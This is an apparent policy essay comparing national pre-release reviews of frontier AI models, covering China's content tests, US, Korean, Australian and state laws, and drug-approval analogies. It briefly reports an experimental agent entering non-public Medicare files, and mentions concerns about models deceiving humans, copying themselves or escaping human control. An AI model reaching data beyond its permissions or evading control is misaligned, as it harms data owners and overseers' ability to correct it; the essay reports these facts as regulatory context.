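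No public record or report identifies GPT, Claude, Gemini or any other foreign frontier model as having completed a filing. Their developers may never have applied, so this does not show that the CAC refused one. Sabio warns foreign companies that filing can affect where they host a model, which Chinese entity operates it and how data moves. Sabio also warns that some will discover too late that their overseas model cannot support the process. In an earlier version of the test document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), TC260 told providers that used another company's foundation model to choose one already on file. The 2025 standard dropped that sentence, which removed one written obstacle to building a Chinese service on a foreign model.

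### Political answers and help with cyberattacks

The same answer cannot serve both a student in Shanghai and a student in Toronto who ask a model how China's political system compares with a multiparty democracy. In Shanghai, the model should not refuse, because China's system is on the list of subjects to answer, but its reply must not harm the national image. The student in Toronto would expect the reply to include the usual criticisms.

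A developer can avoid most of the conflicts described so far by following the strictest rule everywhere. It could legally do the same here by giving China's approved answers to users worldwide, because neither Executive Order 14409 nor the EU's AI Act requires a chatbot to criticise a government. But it would then be imposing Chinese censorship on people whose own governments never asked for it, and it would lose customers who noticed. Chinese law therefore conflicts with what makes a product acceptable elsewhere, rather than with another statute.

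It also affects only a handful of the standard's 31 risks, though Chinese officials are least likely to relax the rules on those. American and European developers already try to prevent their models from promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, and few users abroad would object to rules against defamation or the disclosure of trade secrets.

Tests for help with cyberattacks are different because China, the United States and the European Union would all want a model to refuse to plan an intrusion into a power grid. Two governments could use the same simulated network, give the model the same number of attempts and count its successes in the same way. Even if they set different score limits, a developer could build its safeguards to meet the stricter one without making the product unacceptable elsewhere.

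Secrecy would make sharing awkward, as it does with the classified American benchmark, but evaluation methods are easier to share than targets. ChinaTalk's notes on a podcast with Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu list these methods as something China and the United States might agree on.

### Whether a filter removes the conflict

The obvious solution is to keep one underlying model and add a content filter for users in China. The standard already requires providers to screen what users type with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

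But filtering the answers would not help a model pass the 90% test. The test applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as the model's original, direct output before any other processing. If the model wrote a prohibited answer and a filter deleted it, the answer would still count as a failure.

A developer would therefore have to change the model's behaviour, most likely by fine-tuning a separate version for China. Like a separate European version, this would be fairly cheap, because both versions would share the main training run. China would get an altered model, one of the responses the fragmentation argument predicts.

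The rules on training data are harder to satisfy once a model has been trained. The provider must sample each source, such as a website, and exclude it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. A foreign news site that often criticised the Chinese government might exceed the limit. In a later check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, 96% must be acceptable. A developer that had already trained on a broad sweep of the internet and failed these checks would have to retrain the model on different data, because a filter or fine-tuning could not fix the failure.

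It is unclear how strictly the CAC applies these requirements. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that it can enforce the most stringent ones, given the pace of competition and model updates among Chinese companies. If officials mainly check a model's answers, a fine-tuned version would probably be enough. If they fully enforced the data rules against a foreign developer, it would effectively have to train a separate model for China from scratch.

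### The 2026 rules and the gap in the tests

Rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect in July 2026. Chee (2026) explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that providers must make users take breaks, remind them that the companion is not a real person and check their ages. Minors face time limits and cannot have intimate virtual relationships. By the end of October the CAC had reported one filing for such a service. A developer could use the same model for a companion app everywhere and add these features only in China, so the new rules do not create the same difficulty as the political tests.

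Less has changed for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that generates content for the public can fall under the 2023 Measures, but the standard covers only what a model writes, not what it does with access to a computer. In July, the city of Wuhan consulted on measures to support agent development, which is industrial policy rather than safety review. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, noted the consultation and reported that the national planning agency wanted faster work on a general AI law.

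A larger gap is that the standard does not list cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control among its 31 risks, so a model that was exceptionally good at hacking could pass every test. Instructions for making a pathogen might fail under a general heading, such as endangering people's health, but nothing requires a provider to ask the model about them.

In 2024, TC260, the committee that prepares China's cybersecurity standards, told providers to watch for models that could deceive humans, copy themselves, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard left this warning out. That is formally a step back, but it did not remove a safeguard, because the 2024 passage included no test for these abilities.

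Officials have since begun to treat cyber risk more seriously. During a campaign against AI abuses that led to action against more than 14,000 products, the CAC required MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects the regulator to add cyber tests to the existing filing process. In a July speech quoted in ChinaTalk's essay on possible Chinese responses to Mythos, Xi Jinping called for AI that "always remains under human control". These are signs of intent, but none is a published test with a pass mark.

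For now, a developer that complied with the written rules could file a model, pass the content tests and release a powerful hacking tool. Sheehan thinks this is unlikely, and the podcast notes call an unannounced release "very bold and self-destructive behavior". The CAC can create problems for any company that embarrasses it, even over risks the standard omits. China has also started to use its power as the developers' home government. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry has required companies to register exports of certain AI technologies since 16 October, while it considers permanent controls.

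### Whether Washington copied Beijing

Two American commentators compared the American and Chinese systems in early May 2026, when CAISI had just signed new testing agreements and the White House was still drafting its executive order. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, wrote that American testing closely resembled a tool China already used, because both governments wanted to see powerful models before release, but that the two regimes were not the same. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, feared that the resemblance would grow. He argued that an administration able to delay a launch might first demand protection against cyberattacks and eventually ask why a model disagreed with federal policy.

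| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on services within its scope | Voluntary under Executive Order 14409 |
| Trigger | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Advanced cyber capability |
| Main purpose | Control of political and social content | Defence against cyberattacks |
| Main tester | The provider, with access for the CAC | Government specialists |
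| Test method | Public | Classified benchmark |
| Time limit | None in the Measures | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

There is little evidence that the United States copied these features from China. The American order does not use China's trigger, list of risks or pass marks, and neither Carvao nor Loesel identifies an American drafter who used the Chinese rules as a source. The two governments could have arrived at early review separately. The difference in purpose also matters to developers, who can sell a model with cyber safeguards worldwide more easily than one with Chinese political limits. A foreign company can learn more about how to pass the Chinese tests than about how officials decide which models the American review covers.

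Loesel's warning about drift is better founded, though he and Sheehan describe opposite trends in the Chinese system. Loesel says a light registry became a licensing regime when officials withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. Sheehan says the licences of 2023 later became more like registration. They may be describing different periods, since the slow first approvals support Loesel's account and the hundreds of filings since then support Sheehan's. The CAC can still refuse a service, however, so the easier process has not reduced its power.

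In practice the two countries' systems are closer than they look in the table. According to ChinaTalk's interviewer, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the American arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". It began as voluntary, but the government then showed with Fable 5 that it could take a model away. China's registration was a legal duty from the start and has since become routine.

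China may in turn borrow from the United States. Sheehan expects China to respond to its first Mythos-level model with a state-run version of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Government bodies would get the model first, to repair their own systems, followed by selected companies and then the public. Xu also expected a delay that would give banks and public infrastructure time to fix their software, but he was less sure that China would follow the American example. If the CAC adopted a stage of restricted access, it would be closer to the trusted-partner stage of the American order than any part of that order is to the 2023 Measures.

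## What later lawmakers copied in India, South Korea, Australia and the American states

Two governments with similar AI laws may have influenced each other, or they may have reacted separately to the same technology. Political scientists call the first process policy diffusion. In their introduction to a journal issue on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say it occurs when a government's decisions depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices. Their null hypothesis, which stands until evidence rules it out, is that each government decided alone.

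They describe four mechanisms of diffusion. Their article is much older than frontier AI, so the last column of this table extends their reasoning to AI review.

| Mechanism | Why a government follows others | What it predicts for AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Results elsewhere change its beliefs about what works | Reviews spread after one of them visibly prevents harm, and adopters cite the results |
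| Emulation | It follows respected countries, peers or experts without good evidence that the policy works | Laws share wording and institutions, even in countries without the staff to run them |
| Competition | It fears losing investment or exports to a rival | Countries that want data centres and AI companies weaken their reviews to match a lighter rival |
| Coercion | A stronger government or institution changes its incentives | Countries that depend on another's models or market adopt the rules it wants and drop those it dislikes |

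The fragmentation argument depends on reviews multiplying, but competition for investment would more often lead governments to remove them. Coercion could lead governments to either add or remove reviews. *Policy Diffusion*, a later paper on the theory, distinguishes coercion from the other three mechanisms because a powerful country or organisation enforces the policy from outside.

Learning does not guarantee good policy. Simmons and colleagues summarise a study of rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments paid close attention to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. Lawmakers could be just as selective about AI review, noticing the flaws that British testers found and ignoring the cost of the tests, or the reverse.

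Timing alone cannot establish any of the four, because Anthropic's Mythos alarmed many governments at once in April 2026.

### India's permission rule of March 2024

India briefly adopted the strictest rule of any government in this group. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory that required online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an under-tested or unreliable AI model. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report within 15 days what they had done to comply. The advisory did not define "under-tested", describe any tests or specify how long officials would take to answer.

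India's IT ministry issued an advisory requiring labels and government permission for some AI models about a week after a row over Google's Gemini, which had told a user that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. Start-up founders and investors objected to the permission rule. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, said the government had aimed the advisory at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with one that kept the labels but dropped the permission requirement.

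India cannot have copied the American order on frontier models, which came more than two years later. It could have copied China, whose registration rules were already in force and whose government shared its worry about what chatbots wrote about politics. But the Indian advisory relied on India's own law on the duties of online platforms, and a government embarrassed by a chatbot could easily think of requiring permission first without a foreign example.

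Competition may explain the withdrawal, because critics argued that the rule would hold Indian start-ups back, but ordinary domestic lobbying would also explain it. India has not required pre-release permission since then. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the ministry concluded that the country could rely on existing statutes and did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Its binding rules have focused on matters such as labelling synthetic media.

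### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers much more than frontier models. For example, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

Article 32 contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations of training computation, ten times the European figure. It adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights, so a model can pass the threshold and still fall outside the article. A developer covered by the article has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle. It also has to run a system for monitoring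 and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Under the Act, a company does not need the ministry to approve those results before it releases a model. The minister can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but an order to stop could still matter.

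South Korea's law covers foreign providers if their conduct abroad affects the Korean market or Korean users. Those above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in the country. One threshold is an average of a million daily Korean users, which a popular American chatbot could easily meet.

Parts of South Korea's rules resemble earlier foreign ones, though neither similarity below is strong evidence of copying. The 10^26 figure matches President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but lawmakers who want a round number near the frontier have only a few powers of ten to choose from. The EU also requires foreign model developers to appoint a local representative, but South Korea had already required large foreign internet companies to do so for privacy purposes. The number is more likely to have been copied, because the American order had made it a familiar definition of the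 frontier by the time Korean officials wrote their decree.

### Australia's planned law

Australia is still writing its law. The government promised national AI standards in July 2026, in the release *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton), before it knew about the incident that has since shaped the debate. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the unit drafting them. The unit's early priorities were copyright protection and energy and water standards for large data centres, and it also has the job of attracting AI training to Australia.

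On 18 June an experimental OpenAI agent got into non-public files behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The agent took no sensitive personal data. The delay in reporting angered ministers as much as the breach did.

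Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, explained the government's thinking in a speech on 8 October. According to a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, he argued that voluntary codes are too weak when companies face competitive pressure and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He preferred a law that sets a standard for a company's safety process and leaves the company to find, test and manage the risks.

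On 10 November the government announced what frontier AI companies would have to do. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, lists six duties:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
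- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". They would apply to all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia", according to the ministers' statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for deciding which models would be covered. Earlier reports differ on the timetable. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the bill was expected in early 2027, while UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing an ABC report, said the government was aiming for the end of 2026. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, confirmed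 in November that officials were still writing the bill.

The most important gap for developers is that the phrase "allow independent evaluation" leaves the timing open. If a company had to complete an evaluation before offering a model in Australia, the law would create a pre-release review, and a slow evaluator could delay a launch. If the company only had to admit evaluators at some point, the law would resemble European supervision.

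The EU already supervises how developers manage systemic risks and can compel access to their models, and Illinois has legislated for independent audits. These precedents make it hard to accept Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover", reported in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, as far as the duties are concerned. The description would be fairer for some of the criminal law proposals the government has agreed to consider. One would make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model goes on to cause.

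Even so, Australia's duties may not have come from abroad. Charlton compared his approach with the regulation of workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banking and aviation, which suggests that the government drew on familiar methods of supervision as well as foreign AI laws. The OpenAI breach then gave it a domestic reason to act and to emphasise incident reporting. According to Piper Alderman, each of the six duties also reflects a recommendation in a parliamentary committee's letter of 12 October, so their immediate source was Australian. The committee may have taken its ideas from elsewhere, but a resemblance to the European code doesn't show that it did.

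Competition for investment gives Australia a reason to avoid strict rules. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, and the government wants more such projects. The committee nonetheless proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Because this rule would apply to development, a company could avoid it by training elsewhere, whereas the Office of AI wants companies to train in Australia. The six duties announced in November did not include this proposal.

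Australia may also struggle to find enough testers. Officials said the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified assessors would come from. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang (1993) that found a comparable problem in labour law, where developing countries ratified international welfare treaties that they lacked the money to carry out. Australia is rich and could hire the staff, but until it does, most of the required evaluations will not be done.

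### California, New York and Illinois

The American states offer the clearest evidence of copying. California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. All three laws impose the four duties that CSIS found across its comparison, including the duty to publish a safety framework.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
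|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audit duty from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Disclose whether one took place | Disclose whether one took place | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS gives January 2027 as California's start date, but that is New York's.

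California and New York both apply their main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. A bill in Massachusetts uses the same test. Michigan's bill and an earlier one in Illinois, H.B. 3506, would instead have covered a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks this test was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

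On paper, the choice of threshold greatly changes how many models a law covers. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's database listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold would cover all of them, and the Californian one only the top three. But those three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, which were no longer the leading models. The database probably lacks estimates for many newer models, because their developers rarely publish the number of operations. The real number of models above 10^26 is therefore likely to be higher, and outsiders cannot easily check which models the state laws cover.

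### How the state laws came to match

New York's RAISE Act became more like California's S.B. 53 as it went through the legislature. An early version covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million, as well as cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. The final version kept the computing threshold, replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and dropped the mention of distilled models. It also lowered the number of deaths that define a catastrophe from 100 to 50, added loss of control over AI to the list of risks and replaced a duty to obtain an outside audit with a duty to disclose whether one took place. In each case the final text matches S.B. 53.

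Laws could match by chance on one of these points, but hardly on all of them. Ziosi and colleagues write in a Carnegie Endowment study that S.B. 53 "already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". One of them has since joined Anthropic, another works for the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the study has moved to OpenAI. These ties give them reason to think highly of California's influence, but the changes to the New York bill support their claim.

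Evidence that earlier laws worked cannot explain much of this copying. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before S.B. 53 had taken effect, and the later amendments came too soon for anyone to know whether California's law had prevented harm. Legislators could, however, learn what a governor would sign and what companies would tolerate. California's governor had vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, and legislators had added compulsory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 and then dropped it during drafting. New York also dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois then kept the audit, so it did not simply adopt its predecessors' compromise.

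Emulation fits better, especially emulation through experts who carry ideas between governments. CSIS names some of these experts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group on the code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after vetoing S.B. 1047. State lawmakers also coordinated with each other, and many campaign groups worked on both the European code and the American bills.

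CSIS doubts that the EU exported its rules to the American states. It describes the process as "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners shaped several sets of rules at once. The Brussels effect sometimes ran in reverse, since Biden's order became a benchmark for EU negotiators while they were writing the chapter on general-purpose models.

Companies also supplied some of the content. Anthropic published a transparency framework in 2025 and offered it to legislators as a model for state, federal or international law. Frontier developers were already writing safety frameworks by then, so legislatures that required them were partly copying industry practice. This makes the laws easier to comply with, but their similarity is weak evidence of how well they work. CSIS calls the shared duties a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index,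 which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

### The federal case against state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national framework to replace state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. That summer Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national framework that would preempt, or override, existing and future state bills.

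An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so S.B. 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The threat to withhold money discourages states from copying one another, and Simmons and colleagues would call it coercion.

The case for preemption is strongest where one state's choice affects the whole country. Developers sell a model nationwide and are unlikely to train a separate one for Illinois. If the Illinois audit finds a flaw, the developer will probably fix it for everyone. Illinois has less than 4% of the American population, and voters elsewhere had no say in its law. States have also introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects in the past few years. Even a company that could comply with them all would have to pay lawyers to find out what they require, and that cost would be hardest for small companies to bear.

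The frontier laws are a poor example of that burden. California and New York reserve their main duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and those companies can afford the lawyers. The duties also overlap so much that a company can write one safety framework and adjust it for each state. Illinois's audit adds a cost, but it doesn't require developers to change a model in a way that another state forbids. The case for preemption is stronger against state AI laws in general, and against frontier laws that states have not yet written, than against the three that exist.

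If Congress preempted S.B. 53 and similar state laws without replacing them, it would also leave no American statute requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. The federal review is voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release. CSIS would rather use the state laws as the basis for a federal one. Developers would then have one set of deadlines, and foreign governments would have one American law to compare with their own.

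### Which powers spread, and what the differences cost

These cases support the premise that countries copy one another, but only for mild rules. Disclosure requirements spread from California to New York and Illinois. South Korea requires reports to a ministry, and Australia plans to require both published frameworks and reports. Apart from India's two-week experiment, none of these governments has required official approval before the release of every new frontier model, though Australia could still do so. None has copied the American 30-day review either, but it was only six months old in early December. Parliaments usually need longer than that to pass a law, so it is too early to conclude that nobody will copy it.

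A developer can comply with most of these laws at once, even though they differ. Suppose an AI agent seriously disrupts a power grid without putting anyone in immediate danger. The European code calls for a report within two days, New York's law within 72 hours, and California's within 15 days. The developer can write its first report within two days and send versions of it to all three authorities. It will know less then than after two weeks, so it may have to send corrections, and each authority may ask its own questions. Record-keeping is simpler. The EU calls for documents to be kept for ten years, and the American laws generally for the life of the model plus five years, so a company can keep them until the later date.

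States with identically worded laws may still end up with different requirements. Ziosi and colleagues point out that California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois will face similar decisions. If one state accepted a short summary of a company's tests and another demanded the underlying data, the company would have to provide the data even though the two statutes matched. Each additional state would add work, but the company could still offer the same model in all of them.

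A more serious conflict could arise in Australia, where the parliamentary committee's final report recommends embedding evaluators in AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Like the European Commission's power to demand a model's weights, this could conflict with American export controls. Under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, a developer would need a licence to admit an Australian evaluator, but it might lose the right to operate in Australia if it refused entry.

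The committee seems to have seen part of the difficulty. Its report notes that even a close ally's export controls can cut off access, and suggests that companies training abroad could meet the Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. An American institute could then do the work inside an American laboratory and share what it was allowed to. By early December this was still only one of the report's 46 recommendations.

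## Separate national approvals of medicines and aircraft

Australia's parliamentary committee wanted a way to use safety tests done in another country. Drug and aircraft regulators have worked on the same problem for decades. Drug regulators share much of the evidence but decide separately. Aviation regulators usually build on the work of the manufacturer's home authority, an arrangement that was severely strained after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

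### Why countries approve medicines separately

A company with a new medicine applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States and usually to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to sell it in the EU. Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and many other countries run their own reviews, so a dozen agencies can examine nearly the same evidence for one medicine.

Governments keep the power to approve medicines partly because voters blame them when a medicine does harm. The right decision can also differ between countries. A drug with a serious side effect may be worth approving where the disease is common and doctors have nothing better, but not where a safer treatment exists.

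Separate reviews also protect countries from each other's mistakes. Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market. The argument for having several governments review AI models depends on cases like this, in which one government catches what others missed. But when Kelsey objected that the testing was inadequate, doctors had not yet established the link with birth defects, so luck played a part. And as Seidman recounted in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, doctors still gave thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug. Ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

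Britain and the United States both tightened their controls after the disaster. The American changes were compulsory from the start. In Britain, companies voluntarily promised not to market a drug against the advice of an expert committee, until a statute replaced this scheme in 1971.

### The American drug lag

Until 1962 an American company had to show only that a drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within a fixed period of at most 180 days. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required proof that the drug also worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over human trials. Applications became much longer. Seidman cites the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic ten years later.

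Critics called the resulting delay the "drug lag". *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that, of the drugs that reached only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many reached Britain. Propranolol, an important heart drug, went on sale in Britain three years before it did in the United States, according to Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development*. The FDA then took five more years to approve it for angina, and in the mid-1970s still had not approved it for high blood pressure.

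A count of drugs does not show whether they were worth having. Wardell and Lasagna reviewed the medical evidence and judged that the United States had lost more than it gained, because British patients got useful drugs earlier and the extra harm they suffered was small compared with the harm older drugs were already doing. Econlib cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe drugs because nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, reached the United States five years later than Britain. That estimate can be right only if many American doctors would have switched to nitrazepam.

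In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how many drugs the law had kept from being introduced anywhere. He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. The model predicted that without the new law, companies would have introduced about 41 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 they introduced about 16 a year.

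Patients could still have benefited if the missing drugs were mostly useless. Peltzman reasoned that if false claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, they would have stopped as they gained experience with them, and sales of drugs launched before 1962 would have fallen over time. Those sales mostly held up. He also looked at hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs. One year after launch, the new drugs of 1960–62 had 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories and 14% of sales elsewhere. After four years, the experts had moved toward ordinary doctors' choices, and the drugs had 11.8% of hospital sales and 13.6% of sales elsewhere.

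Peltzman concluded that the law saved patients some money on ineffective drugs, but that they lost several times as much by not getting useful ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. His article covered effectiveness, and he left the law's effect on safety to a separate study.

### How well the drug-lag evidence held up

FDA officials criticized Peltzman's findings at Senate hearings in 1973. They said the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which was true, but his model had allowed for that. Their better objection was that he had counted every new drug equally, and that the number of important ones had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that officials had decided subjectively which drugs were important, and that an unpublished version of their own list showed a significant change.

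The officials also told the senators that Americans could get treatment as safe and effective as any in the world. In September 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew that claim and accepted that American standards inevitably caused some delay, but he still opposed repealing the law.

Peltzman's estimate rests on 15 annual observations, and other things besides American law changed after 1962, but the officials did not press this weakness. A comparison with Britain gives a rough check. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 and only 0.52 in 1966–71, a fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implied that the American figure for those later years was 66% below what it would have been without the new law. He explained the difference by arguing that the law had also reduced the number of British drugs, since companies would not develop a drug for Britain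 alone if they could not afford to get it through the FDA. If he was right, one large country's review reduced the choice of medicines in countries that had not adopted it.

At the hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman named practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs on sale in Britain. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. An economist working on the government's own review of drug regulation concluded that the available evidence could not show whether the 1962 law had helped or harmed consumers overall. That seems a fair judgement of the law's overall effect, but there is little doubt that useful drugs arrived late.

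The law was not the only cause of the delay in US approvals. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and members of its staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block them. The agency then reorganised its reviewers. Wardell and Lasagna found that the gap with Britain narrowed in most areas between 1972 and 1974 and that the British lead in antibacterial drugs disappeared, although the statute had not changed. The text of an AI review law may likewise be a poor guide to how long a developer will wait.

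Officials also had reason to be slow to approve drugs. An FDA commissioner said he could not find one congressional hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug, while hearings on drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. Seidman explains that the victims of a bad approval can testify, whereas people who die for lack of a drug rarely know that this is the cause. An agency reviewing AI models would likewise have more to fear from approving a model than from holding it back, and if there were ten such agencies, each would have this incentive.

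Wardell's comparisons covered the years when the gap was widest, but a gap remained afterwards. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was 1.9 years behind Britain in both 1978–82 and 1983–87. The delay ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a literature review, found long delays in Sweden and Norway too.

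The gap has since reversed. From 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Downing, Zhang and Ross reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017 that the FDA took a median of 306 days to review new medicines approved between 2011 and 2015, while the EMA took 383. Europeans can wait much longer than the extra 77 days, because national health systems negotiate prices after approval and companies often launch first in the countries that pay most. A late launch is therefore weak evidence of a slow safety review, for both medicines and AI models.

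### What drug regulators harmonised

Drug regulators have removed much of the duplication without giving up their separate decisions. In 1990, Europe, Japan and the United States and their drug industries set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Its guidelines cover animal tests, clinical trials and manufacturing quality, so that one set of studies can serve several authorities. In 2000 the founders agreed on a Common Technical Document, which puts the evidence in the same order everywhere. Only its first module, for local forms and labels, differs by region.

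Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main cost of approval is the experiments a company has to run beforehand, not the agency's decision. A company that can submit the same trial to American and Japanese regulators therefore avoids most of the expense of having two regulators, even if each takes a year to review the results.

The EU and the United States went further with factory inspections. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each accepts the other's reports on whether a plant meets manufacturing standards. They signed the first version in 1998, but the FDA assessed each EU country's inspectors separately and did not finish recognising them all for human medicines until 2019. It thus took two friendly governments two decades to accept each other's findings on a fairly narrow question that inspectors can check on site.

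Regulators can also review the same product at the same time. In Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company submits a cancer drug to several countries at once and their reviewers discuss it together. The FDA and its Australian and Canadian counterparts announced the first joint result that September, for a drug combination for cancer of the womb lining. Each authority still makes its own decision and can refuse a drug that the others approve. Orbis shortens the wait much as parallel reviews of AI models would.

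Since 2024, Britain has used reliance, treating another authority's findings as evidence but making the decision itself. A company can submit an approval from the FDA, the EMA or one of several other regulators, and British officials then aim to decide faster than if they reviewed the medicine from scratch.

Only the EU has replaced many national decisions with one. The EMA assesses a medicine, and the European Commission then issues a licence valid in every member state. This is possible because the member states share a legislature and a court, which the United States, Britain and China do not.

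### One vaccine and several decisions

Regulators can reach different decisions on similar evidence, as they did with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Britain authorised it on 30 December 2020 and the EU on 29 January 2021. Five days later, Switzerland's regulator declined to approve it without more trial data. The company ran a large trial in the United States, but in 2022 it dropped its plan to apply for approval there, when the country already had plenty of other vaccines.

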